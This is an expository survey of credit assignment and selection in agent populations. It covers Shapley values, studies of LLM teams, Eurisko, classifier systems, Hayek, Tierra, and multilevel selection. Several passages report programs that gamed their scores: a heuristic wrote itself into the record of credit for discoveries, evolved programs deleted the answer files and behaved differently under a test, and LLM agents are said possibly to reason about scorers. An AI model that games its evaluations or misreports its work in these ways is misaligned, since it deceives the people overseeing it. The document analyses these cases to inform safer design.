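That advantage depends on holding the other agents' luck constant. In a simulation, the operator can repeat the same random events with and without an agent, which cancels most of the noise, but language-model agents behave differently on every run. If a team succeeds on about half of its tasks and the operator tests it on 100 tasks with an agent and 100 without, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point would take about 5,000 tasks with the agent and 5,000 without.

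Factored rewards are also not enough to decide which agents to copy. A high difference reward means that the team would perform much worse without the agent, but a second copy may add nothing. This can happen with a coordinator, since most teams need only one.

### Substitutes and the Shapley value

Difference rewards can fail badly when agents can replace each other. For example, suppose a team of two identical coders and a checker delivers 12 features a week. Without the checker, one or both coders deliver 9. The checker alone delivers none. Removing either coder leaves output at 12 because the other does the work, so each coder's difference reward is 0.

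The **Shapley value**, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also takes smaller teams into account. It credits each agent with the team's average gain when that agent joins, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. The first coder joins before the second in three of the six orders. It adds 9 in two of them and 12 in the one where the checker is already there. In the other three orders it adds nothing, so its value is (9 + 9 + 12) / 6 = 5. The checker adds 3 in the four orders where a coder has already joined, so its value is 12 / 6 = 2.

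| Agent | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| First coder | 0 | 5 |
| Second coder | 0 | 5 |
| Checker | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 12 |

The two methods rank the agents in opposite orders, and a spawning rule based on either could reduce the team's output. Removing every agent with a difference reward of 0 would delete both coders, and output would fall from 12 to 0. Replacing the agent with the lowest Shapley value by a copy of one with the highest would leave three coders, who deliver 9. The operator could safely remove one coder and then recalculate, and the other coder's difference reward would rise from 0 to 12. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that a single number per agent is enough only if the agents' contributions add up. Otherwise, an agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present.

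The Shapley value is the only division of credit that distributes the team's whole result, gives nothing to agents that never add anything, treats interchangeable agents equally, and adds up across tasks. These properties make it fair, but *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that fair credit can reward the wrong choice. Suppose an agent can either build a feature on a colleague's library or write an inferior version alone. Using the library produces a value of 10, but all of it is due to the colleague, so the agent's Shapley value is 0. Working alone produces a value of only 1, but the agent's Shapley value is 1. Copying by Shapley value would therefore favor agents that rebuild everything themselves.

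Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the conflict disappears if we drop both the requirement that credit add up and a weaker version of it. Their example divides the result equally among everyone who could have contributed, which is close to a shared team score. A difference reward also avoids the problem, provided the operator subtracts the same amount whichever option the agent chooses. It does so by giving up the requirement that rewards add up to the team's result.

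### Credit among language-model agents

Calculating exact Shapley values for n agents requires a result for each of the 2^n subsets of the team. Leaving out one agent at a time requires only n + 1 results. For ten agents, that is 1,024 results compared with 11.

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared rankings from leaving out one agent at a time with rankings by Shapley value. They ran teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents on planning, office work, web research and programming, and computed exact Shapley values from every subset of each team. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers altered the agents. Methods that used many subsets took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leaving out one agent at a time. Agreement was best when one agent was indispensable, such as the only coder. In the office team, where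 two agents had the same role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Such duplicates will be common in a population full of copies, so leaving out one agent at a time is least reliable where a spawning rule has copied agents most.

Asking a language model to judge how the team would have done without an agent takes even less compute, but Lu and colleagues found that these judgments did not reproduce the effects of real removal. On the planning tasks, the judge's predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no more reliable as a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Peer ratings in a composite score may have a similar weakness if they rest on an agent's guess about how much worse the team would have done without a colleague.

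Identifying the agent behind a failure is also difficult. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 language-model teams. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and no method identified the decisive step in more than 14.2%. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to benchmarks that accept only one answer, because a failure can have several reasonable explanations.

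Two newer approaches try to avoid running many reduced teams. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) used a language model to trace which earlier statements each part of a team's answer depended on, then calculated credit from that single record. In a three-agent medical team, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every subset, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.814 with the Shapley ranking. This result is encouraging, but the researchers chose a workflow that met the conditions under which the two methods should agree. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that replaces a particular message with sampled alternatives and lets the team continue from there. The comparison is unbiased if the agents depend only on the recorded conversation, but private memory missing from the record would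 make it invalid. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the computation needed for such comparisons by reusing samples that training generates anyway.

Even when an agent's credit is measured perfectly, it depends on which outcome is measured and which change to the team the operator is considering. Lu and colleagues examined a medical consulting team by replacing the language model behind one agent at a time. The ranking of agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy was nearly the reverse of the ranking by their effect on ethical reasoning. Giving three of the agents a different model raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. A spawning rule usually replaces an agent with a copy of another, rather than changing its model or only removing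 it, so the most relevant comparison is between the current team and the team with that copy in it.

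## What did earlier populations of evolving programs do with their scores?

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers began to build populations of small programs and rules that survived or disappeared according to a score, and they already faced the practical problem of dividing credit among the members of a group. Most of these programs had no representation of what the score was for, so they show what a spawning rule can produce when the things it copies have no intentions.

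### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that would find new ideas in a field and new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding more. *EURISKO* (1983) describes his program, in which every concept and heuristic had a record with named slots. One slot held its creator's name and another held its Worth, a number from 0 to 1000. Worth was a composite score that reflected how compact an item was, how little computer time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies Eurisko had built with it, and how often changing it had led to something useful.

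Other things being equal, Eurisko chose to run heuristics with higher Worth. It also applied heuristics to each other to produce new versions and deleted versions that did badly.

One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible Worth, and Lenat at first could not see why. It turned out that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic put its name in the creator slots of the most valuable new concepts. In both versions, H59 got its high score entirely by claiming credit for discoveries that would have been just as good without it.

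Eurisko reasonably rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, but its flaw was letting them edit the record of which heuristic had made each discovery. They could also edit the rest of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally moved a small part of the code to where they could not edit it.

Eurisko is better known for winning the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, kept the designs that won, and drew new design rules from them. It started with twenty large ships, much like most human players' fleets, and ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. It won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organizers had changed the rules.

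Much of Eurisko's advantage came from loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat admitted that such findings had little to do with real naval design, but they served his goal, which was to win the tournament. If a navy had used the game to choose its ships, the same trick would have improved a design's results in the game without making the ship any better.

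Lenat checked Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of computing time, deleted heuristics he considered invalid, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Eurisko is therefore weak evidence of what selection does without supervision.

### Holland's classifier systems

John Holland of the University of Michigan developed classifier systems, populations of simple rules that each have a condition and an action. Rules can trigger one another by posting messages, so a reward may depend on a chain of rules but arrive only after the last one has acted. Holland shared the reward through a method called the bucket brigade. Every rule has a strength and bids a fixed fraction of it for the right to act. A rule that acts passes its bid to the rule that acted before it, and the last rule receives the reward.

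Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, which goes to the rule that acted before it. A acts first, so its bid goes to no other rule. In the first pass, C gives 10 to B and receives the reward of 50, so its strength rises to 140. In the second pass, C bids 14, and B begins to gain because it still bids only 10.

| Passes completed | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
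|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 20 | 229 | 343 | 451 |
| In the long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the long run, each rule gives up 50 and receives 50, so its strength is ten times the reward it leads to. But the reward moves back toward the start of the chain by only one link per pass.

Holland combined these payments with a genetic algorithm, which copied strong rules with changes and replaced weak ones. After 20 passes, C is about twice as strong as A, so under proportional copying it leaves about twice as many copies. But C earns nothing unless A acts first, so if copies of C replace A, C's income stops.

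Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg described this conflict in a 1989 critical review of classifier systems. Rules have to cooperate to earn a reward, but they compete to reproduce. Waiting for the strengths to settle doesn't fully solve the problem. If one chain leads to a reward of 50 and another to 10, their rules settle at strengths of 500 and 100. The first chain's rules then crowd out the second's, even if the system needs both in different situations. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, cite the 1989 review as observing that classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

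### Overgeneral rules and XCS

Another weakness came from rules with conditions that were too broad. In a simplified example, two situations are equally common. In the first, action X yields 1,000 and action Y yields nothing. In the second, X yields nothing and Y yields 300. A rule's strength is its average payoff, and every rule that recommended the chosen action receives the full payoff.

| Rule | Average payoff | Average error in predicting its payoff |
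|---|---|---|
| In the first situation, do X | 1,000 | 0 |
| In the second situation, do Y | 300 | 0 |
| Always do X | 500 | 500 |

In the second situation, the overgeneral rule "always do X" outbids the correct rule by 500 to 300, and the system earns nothing. The overgeneral rule gets all of its strength from the first situation, where the system would have done X anyway. The system earns an average of 500 per round with the overgeneral rule and 650 without it, a loss of 150, but selection by strength copies that rule more often than the correct rule for the second situation.

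In 1995 Wilson introduced a classifier system called XCS, in which rules reproduce according to how accurately they predict their payoff, whatever its size. The overgeneral rule loses its advantage because it predicts 500 but always receives either 1,000 or nothing. The rule that reliably receives 300 is now as fit as the one that receives 1,000. XCS also picks parents only from rules that match the current situation and recommend the action taken, so rules for high-payoff situations no longer compete directly with rules for low-payoff ones to reproduce.

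Selection for accuracy could have filled the population with very narrow rules, each correct for one input. Wilson avoided this by giving a rule a chance to reproduce only when it applied. One of his test problems used strings of six binary digits, in which the first two digits determine which of the other four is the correct answer. With # standing for either digit, consider three rules that all give the answer 0:

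- 000### matches eight inputs and is always right.
- 0000## is also always right, but it matches only four inputs, so it gets half as many chances to reproduce.
- 00#### matches sixteen inputs but is right for only half of them.

Selection in XCS favors 000###, which is as general as a rule can be without making mistakes. Wilson found that the population did evolve toward such rules.

A rule in XCS can also be accurate without contributing much. One that correctly predicts a payoff of zero for a bad action is as fit as any other equally accurate rule, even though the system should not take that action. XCS can keep such rules because it uses accuracy to decide which rules reproduce, and predicted payoff weighted by accuracy to guide which action to take. An operator of AI agents could likewise assign work by one score and copy agents by another.

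### Selecting rules or rule sets

Holland's method of selecting individual rules became known as the **Michigan approach**. In the **Pittsburgh approach**, which Stephen Smith introduced at the University of Pittsburgh in 1980, each member of the population is a complete set of rules, scored by how well the whole set performs. Rules in the same set don't compete to reproduce, so a rule that starts a chain is copied along with the rule that collects the reward.

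This avoids the bucket brigade, but evaluation takes more computation. A Michigan system with 2,000 rules is a single system that learns as it works, while a Pittsburgh system that divides 2,000 rules into 50 sets of 40 has to test all 50 sets in every generation. A set's score also doesn't show which of its rules were useful, so useless rules can be copied along with the rest of a successful set, much as useless code accumulates in evolved programs.

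### Hayek, an economy of programs

Eric Baum thought the trouble with classifier systems was economic. Rules that were active when a reward arrived usually shared it, so a rule could gain by being active at the right moment even if its action did harm. Baum compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource that nobody owns.

Baum named his alternative Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and first presented it in 1996. In the version he developed with Durdanovic, each agent is a small computer program with some money. The agents bid in a series of auctions for the right to act. Each one estimates the value of the state its actions would produce, and bids that estimate or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward from the world and the next winner's bid.

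Say three agents act in turn and pay 5, 20 and 60, and the final reward is 100. Their profits are 15, 40 and 40. With n agents that pay b₁ to bₙ and a reward of R, total profit is

(b₂ − b₁) + (b₃ − b₂) + … + (R − bₙ) = R − b₁

Payments between agents cancel out, so apart from the first payment, the agents as a group can get money only from the world. An agent that leaves the blocks in a worse state will usually have to sell for less than it paid.

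In Hayek, an agent with more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy the starting sum from its own money. The copy pays its creator a tenth of its profits plus a small fixed amount. Agents also pay a small tax on the computation they use, and the system removes them if their wealth falls below the starting sum. Hayek rewards creators, as Eurisko did, but its agents cannot write themselves into the record as the creators of others.

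Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of colored blocks. The agents had to rebuild the first stack's color pattern on the second stack by moving one block at a time, and earned a reward only if they finished. With a built-in function that counted the correct blocks, Hayek learned to copy stacks of 100 blocks almost every time. In the best run, it copied nearly 90% of stacks of 200. Without the function, it could copy stacks of about 50. The other learning methods they tried could not copy stacks of more than eight blocks, even with the function.

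The agents specialized without being told to. A few "cleaners" removed incorrect blocks, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding correct ones, and "closers" ended the attempt when the stack was complete. Hundreds of agents could act in sequence before any reward arrived. Hayek did less well on other puzzles. It could unscramble about half of a Rubik's Cube, and its best run solved nine of the 40 puzzles in a commercial sliding-car game.

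### What happened when the economic rules were broken

Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions of Hayek that violated its principles. When new agents received money from outside, or a bug created money, the population quickly exploited the new source and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. Suppose the operator gives every new agent 100 units. A parent could move the blocks into a worthless state and sell it for 100 to an offspring that overestimates its value. The offspring goes bankrupt, but the parent can now afford more offspring. Over many rounds, this would favor lineages whose members overpay each other.

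Money could also disappear too quickly. When the tax on computing was too high, the economy collapsed until its agents were essentially random programs.

Property rights also mattered. In ordinary Hayek, the current owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. The researchers replaced this auction with a lottery in which an agent's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, as Wilson had proposed for an earlier classifier system. The lottery version never solved puzzles with more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

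A calculation suggests why. Suppose one agent bids 50 for a promising state and 99 others bid 1 each. The highest bidder wins only about a third of the time (50 in 149), and otherwise the state goes to an agent that has no good use for it. The average price is about 17, so the agent that produced the state receives about a third of what the state is worth.

These controls are good evidence that the payment rules made cooperation possible, at least in this puzzle. But the argument for Hayek assumes that agents accept only profitable deals. New agents are far from that rational, so the researchers relied on bankruptcy to remove the irrational ones. Conserving money also doesn't correct a bad reward. If the world had paid for tall stacks regardless of color, the same market would have produced agents that efficiently built stacks with the wrong colors.

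### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, had no score. Small programs copied themselves in a shared computer memory, with occasional errors. When the memory filled up, the system removed the oldest programs first, but it removed programs sooner if they made many errors. Selection could therefore act only on a program's reproductive success (w).

Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Shorter programs soon appeared and had an advantage because they took less time to copy. One had only 45 instructions and had lost the code for copying. It reproduced by running a neighbor's copying code, which was possible because programs in Tierra could read and execute each other's code but not overwrite it. These parasites could not take over completely because they needed hosts, and their advantage disappeared as hosts became scarce.

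Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites. Next came "hyperparasites", which took over a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Later programs could reproduce only by cooperating with similar neighbors, and cheaters just 27 instructions long evolved to exploit them.

Baum and Durdanovic list Tierra among the systems without enforced property rights. Tierra's parasites did not defeat its purpose, because it had none beyond the experiment. In a population of working agents, however, the same process could favor an agent that drops a resource-intensive ability and relies on other agents for it. This would be efficient as long as those other agents remain, but it would save nothing if every agent did it.

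### Programs that met the measure and missed the purpose

Researchers who work with evolving programs have long told each other stories about unexpected results. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected first-hand accounts of these results and checked the facts.

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and selected them for speed. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Sims then gave the creatures time to settle before he measured their movement.

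Another system repaired faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one case, it had to fix a program that sorted lists, and the score depended on whether the output was in order. One evolved version always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

In a related experiment, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. After one program deleted the files, the scoring code gave every program a perfect score, so selection could no longer favor the better ones.

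A program can also win by making its rivals fail. In a competition to play a game like tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player made moves extremely far from the center. Some opponents crashed because they ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board.

The longest contest in the collection took place in Avida, the system of self-copying programs from the information experiment. Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction still began to speed up, because some programs had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test's fixed inputs.

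Ofria then varied the inputs in the test to match those in the main environment. The programs that spread next randomly either performed or skipped the tasks that sped up reproduction. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any program that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

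These are anecdotes, and people remember and submit the surprising ones. They show that selection can produce such behavior, but not how often it does, because nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researcher intended.

### From small programs to language-model agents

In most of these cases, a program raised its score or left more copies without doing the useful work. H59 edited a record, the overgeneral rule collected payoffs that another rule would have earned anyway, and the evolved repair avoided sorting altogether. Few of the successful remedies adjusted a weight. Lenat protected the records, Wilson changed what reproduction depended on, Baum allowed money to come only from the world, and Ofria moved his measurements into the environment that mattered.

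Random mutation rarely produces a long piece of working code at once, and Hayek stopped improving on Rubik's Cube when the next useful piece became too long to find by chance. A language model that rewrites an agent can add such a piece in one step, whether the piece improves the agent or only gets around the test. Populations of language-model agents may therefore find both kinds of change much sooner, even though they usually have tens of members and run for tens of rounds, while Hayek trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles.

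Agents built on language models also start with far more knowledge than these earlier programs. Lenat thought Eurisko's lack of common sense helped it consider fleets that people would have dismissed. A language model can infer that someone who asks for a sorted list does not want an empty one, so it may avoid many of the absurd solutions in Lehman's collection. But it can also recognize a test and reason about how the scorer works, whereas H59 could only find its trick by blind trial.

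In 2026 researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute rebuilt Hayek's economy with language-model agents. The agents in *Economy of Minds* all share one fixed model but differ in their prompts, bids and wealth. An agent's prompts determine when it may act and what it does. Auctions determine which agent acts during a task, and the population evolves between tasks. The tasks included mathematics, finance and hardware design, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

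Baum's agents began as random code, so selection had to create all of their competence. Here the shared model supplies most of that competence, and selection mainly affects how the agents divide the work. Property rights may also be harder to enforce among agents that communicate in language, because an agent that takes over a half-finished report or program may have to rely on its predecessor's description, whereas Hayek's bidders could inspect the blocks themselves. An agent could then profit by making poor work sound valuable, even in an economy where no money is created or lost.

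## Does it matter whether agents or teams are scored?

An operator whose agents work in teams has to choose the level of selection, which is the unit whose score decides copying. The same choice arose in classifier systems, where the Michigan approach copied single rules and the Pittsburgh approach copied whole sets of rules. It matters because an agent can leave more copies than its teammates by doing things that harm the team. The group version of the Price equation, from 1972, measures selection within teams separately from selection between them.

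### Two teams of four

Suppose some agents help their teammates, for example by reviewing their code. Reviewing takes time away from an agent's own tasks, so a helper leaves one fewer copy than a non-helper in the same team. But all members of a team with many helpers score higher and leave more copies.

| Team | Helpers | Copies per helper | Non-helpers | Copies per non-helper | Helpers' share before | Helpers' share after |
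|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 12/17 = 0.71 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Both | 4 | | 4 | | 0.50 | 13/24 = 0.54 |

The helpers' share falls within each team but rises overall, because team X, which has most of the helpers, leaves 17 copies and team Y leaves only 7.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In a classic example, women had a lower overall rate of graduate admission at Berkeley than men, but not within individual departments, because they tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson compared the evolution of altruism to this case. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, considers the analogy poor because women's applications supposedly did not cause the departments' low admission rates, whereas altruists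 do cause their groups to do well.

### The two-level equation

To derive the equation, treat each team as a single parent. Let Z be the average trait value in a team, W the average number of copies per member, and ΔZ the difference between the average trait value of all the team's copies and Z. For teams of equal size, the Price equation becomes

change in mean z = Cov(W, Z) / mean w + E[W × ΔZ] / mean w

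The second term now covers everything that happens inside teams, which is how *The Price Equation Program* interprets it. The Price equation also holds within each team:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) within the team + average of w × Δz within the team

Substituting this into the first equation gives

**change in mean z = Cov(W, Z) / mean w + E[Cov(w, z) within teams] / mean w + E[w × Δz] / mean w**

The selection term is now the sum of a covariance between teams and an average covariance within teams. The transmission term is unchanged. If teams differ in size, each counts in proportion to its number of members.

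In the example, agents leave 3 copies on average. Team X averages 4.25 copies per agent (W) and has a helper share (Z) of 0.75, while team Y averages 1.75 copies and has a helper share of 0.25. Each team differs from the overall averages by 1.25 copies and 0.25 in helper share, so the covariance between teams is 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125. Within each team, the covariance of copies and helping is −0.1875. Dividing both covariances by the average of 3 copies gives +0.104 between teams and −0.063 within them. If copying is exact, the helpers' share rises by the sum, about 0.042.

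### Which agents compete for the same places

An operator could use the scores of these eight agents in several ways:

| How the operator fills the places | Between-team term | Within-team term | New share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent leaves the copies listed above | +0.104 | −0.063 | 0.54 |
| Each team refills its own four places, in proportion to its members' copies | 0 | −0.076 | 0.42 |
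| Each team leaves the same total as above, divided equally among its members | +0.104 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only the better team leaves copies | +0.250 | 0 | 0.75 |

The second rule removes the advantage of belonging to a helpful team, because every team keeps its size. Each team's best members still leave the most copies, so only the disadvantage of helping is left. The last two rules remove selection within teams, so a team's members have what *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* calls a shared fate. Helpers then gain only if teams with more of them do better, as with any shared score.

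*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar effect among language models playing a game in which a group risks losing its money if its contributions miss a target. When selection compared only the players at one table, it favored the model that contributed least, Qwen3-235B. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In populations of at least about seven or eight agents, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead when the risk was moderate or high. The favored models changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a candidate, so the result is better evidence about comparing agents within a small group than about these two models.

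### Why teams have to be re-formed

The rise in the helpers' share does not last if copies stay in their parents' team. Suppose that, as in the example, an agent's number of copies is six times the helpers' share of its team, plus 0.5 for a non-helper or minus 0.5 for a helper, but never less than zero. Over five rounds, the overall share of helpers is 0.54, 0.59, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.44. Descendants of team X soon make up almost the whole population, so little difference between teams remains, while the helpers' share within team X keeps falling.

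The operator could instead pool all 24 agents after the first round and form new teams. If every new team had the same 54% of helpers, their share would fall to 0.46 in the next round. If helpers worked only with helpers, it would rise to 0.93. What matters is how much of the variance in helping lies between teams. If F is that fraction, the covariance of copies and helping across the population is

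Cov(w, z) = Var(z) × (6F − 1)

so helping spreads only if more than a sixth of the variance lies between teams.

Chance alone creates some differences between teams. When teams of four are drawn at random from a large population, a quarter of the variance is between teams, which is enough here, but with teams of eight only an eighth is. Larger teams therefore need deliberate sorting that groups helpers together more often than chance would. Willis and colleagues suggest that chance differences helped cooperative attitudes survive in small groups of simulated users.

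*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains the benefit of sorting in two ways. Sorting makes the members of each group more alike, which leaves less scope for selection within groups, and it directs help toward agents that also help. Altruists are still at a disadvantage if they help non-altruists that resemble them only in other traits.

*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* describes an extreme case in microbes, where cooperating cells destroy themselves. The Price equation predicted that cooperators would disappear if every group started with the same mix of cooperators and others. When most groups contained only one type, the advantage of groups with more cooperators could outweigh the cooperators' losses within groups. These effects balanced at an average of only about 1.5 cells per group, which agreed with the experiments. Because cooperating destroys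 the cell, groups must consist almost entirely of one type for selection to favor it.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 W. D. Hamilton approached the same problem from the side of the individual that helps. His rule says that selection favors helping if

**rb > c**

where c is what helping costs the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and r is the relatedness between them. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote his original values for r: "unity for clonal individuals, one-half for sibs", one quarter for half-siblings, and so on.

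The rule follows from the Price equation. Suppose agents work in pairs. Let p be an agent's tendency to help and q its partner's, and suppose copies depend on both in a straight line:

w = constant − c × p + b × q

Then the covariance of copies with helping is

Cov(w, p) = −c × Var(p) + b × Cov(p, q) = Var(p) × (rb − c), with **r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p)**

Relatedness is therefore a slope that measures how much more helpful an agent's partner tends to be when the agent itself is more helpful. If helping loses an agent one copy and gains its partner three, helping spreads when relatedness exceeds one third. Queller describes kin selection as a special case of selection on correlated traits, in which the correlated trait belongs to another individual. Helping spreads because the agents that help also tend to receive help, just as long status reports spread in the earlier example because the agents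 that wrote them also had a better tool.

The formula does not require common ancestry. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the general form of the rule also covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a gene recognize and favor each other even if they are not family.

The two teams of four satisfy Hamilton's rule whether or not an agent counts as one of its own partners. If an agent's partners are its whole team, including itself, then b = 6, c = 1 and r = 0.25, so rb is 1.5, which is greater than c. If its partners are only its teammates, r is zero, because on average half of a helper's teammates are helpers, and so are half of a non-helper's. But c is then −0.5, because a helper gives up one copy and raises the copies of everyone on its team, including itself, by 1.5, which leaves it half a copy better off than if it did not help.

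Both calculations correctly predict that helping spreads. In the first, helping is a sacrifice, but it spreads because helpers are concentrated in the same teams. In the second, helping benefits the helper directly, though it benefits teammates more. Biologists call this weak altruism, and it explains why random teams of four were enough to sustain helping. They would not be enough if helpers received no share of the benefit.

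### Relatedness among agents copied from one template

Two exact copies of an agent might seem to have a relatedness of 1 wherever they are. But Hamilton's rule needs the relatedness between agents that affect each other, and this depends on how the operator assigns them to teams. Suppose half of a large population comes from a template that helps and half from one that does not:

- If each team contains copies of only one template, relatedness within teams is 1, and helping spreads whenever the total benefit exceeds the cost.
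- If the operator fills teams at random, relatedness between teammates is zero, although every agent has many exact copies elsewhere in the population.
- If the operator uses only the template that helps, Var(p) is zero. Relatedness is then undefined, and selection has no differences in helping to act on.

Likewise, sharing a language model does not make two agents related in this sense, because relatedness depends only on inherited differences. Relatedness can also vary by trait. If teammates inherit their prompts from one parent and their tools from several, their relatedness may be 1 for habits written into the prompt and nearly zero for habits that depend on a tool.

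Even in a team of exact copies, rewriting one agent's prompt can bring back selection within the team. If the new prompt stops the agent from helping, the agent still receives help from its teammates and is copied more often than they are, as long as the operator copies agents individually. Starting each new team from a single template keeps such a variant from spreading through a mixed team over many rounds.

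Relatives may also compete for the same places. In a model that Wild and West use, offspring either stay in their birth group, where they compete for a fixed number of places, or leave and risk dying on the way. When nobody yet leaves, selection favors leaving if an individual's relatedness to its groupmates is greater than its risk of death, because leaving frees a place for a relative. Similarly, if four identical agents compete for their team's own four places and one gains extra copies because another helped it, those copies displace copies of the others. Helping then gives no advantage, even with a relatedness of 1.

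Gardner proves that selection tends to improve groups as wholes only if there is almost no selection within them. Exact copying can achieve this, and so can rules that repress competition between members. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the argument to insect colonies in which only the queen reproduces. Selection favors better colonies even if the workers are only distantly related to the queen. But if they are unrelated, selection cannot act on the workers' genes, because the queen doesn't pass them on. If a colony has several queens, or some of its workers reproduce, there is selection within the colony and the argument fails.

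An operator could give a team the same structure by copying only a saved team template, not the working agents. If a worker improves its own prompt during a project, later teams get the improvement only if the operator writes it into the template.

### The debate over group selection

In 1871 Darwin became the first to suggest that selection between groups might explain self-sacrifice among humans, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*. In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists often explained behavior by its benefit to the group or species, without asking whether selfish individuals would do better. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the idea explicit in 1962, arguing that animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food, and that groups without such restraint die out.

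In 1964, John Maynard Smith published a model of mice that live for several generations in separate haystacks, then mix and settle new ones. He assumed that selfish mice would take over any haystack they shared with altruists, so altruism could survive only in haystacks where every founder was altruistic. George Williams argued in 1966 that selection among individuals could explain most supposed group adaptations more simply than group selection could. Many biologists concluded that group selection required small, isolated groups and was usually too weak to matter. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) describes how kin selection, reciprocal help and game theory became the standard explanations of cooperation.

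Price's two-level equation of 1972 changed Hamilton's view of group selection, and in 1975 Hamilton used it to analyze selection at several levels. His original rule had calculated the total change in the population directly. ProSocial World (2022), an organization that Wilson co-founded, argues that this is why Hamilton had not seen group selection in it. The two-level equation shows altruism's disadvantage within groups separately, which makes it clear that selection between groups has to outweigh that disadvantage for altruism to spread.

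Wilson began to revive group selection in the 1970s with models of temporary groups, whose members affect one another's success and then mix with the rest of the population. In these models, group selection requires only that some groups contribute more offspring to the next generation than others. The groups don't have to die out or reproduce as units. Wilson and Sober defended this view in their 1998 book *Unto Others*.

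By then, many theorists had concluded that group selection and kin selection described the same process. Sorting altruists together raises both the variance between groups and the relatedness within them, and in many models the two methods predict the same evolutionary change. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, notes that Sober and Wilson accepted this but argued that group selection is real even if Hamilton's rule can also describe it. Gardner takes the equivalence to mean that "a fierce, decades-long debate had been largely over nothing".

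Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson reopened the argument in 2010 by attacking inclusive fitness, the measure behind Hamilton's rule. It counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, on that of others. The three argued that the theory was neither useful nor necessary to explain insect colonies with sterile workers, and that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". More than a hundred biologists jointly replied that inclusive fitness was as general as the genetic theory of natural selection itself. Other replies cited four decades of field studies that the theory had inspired.

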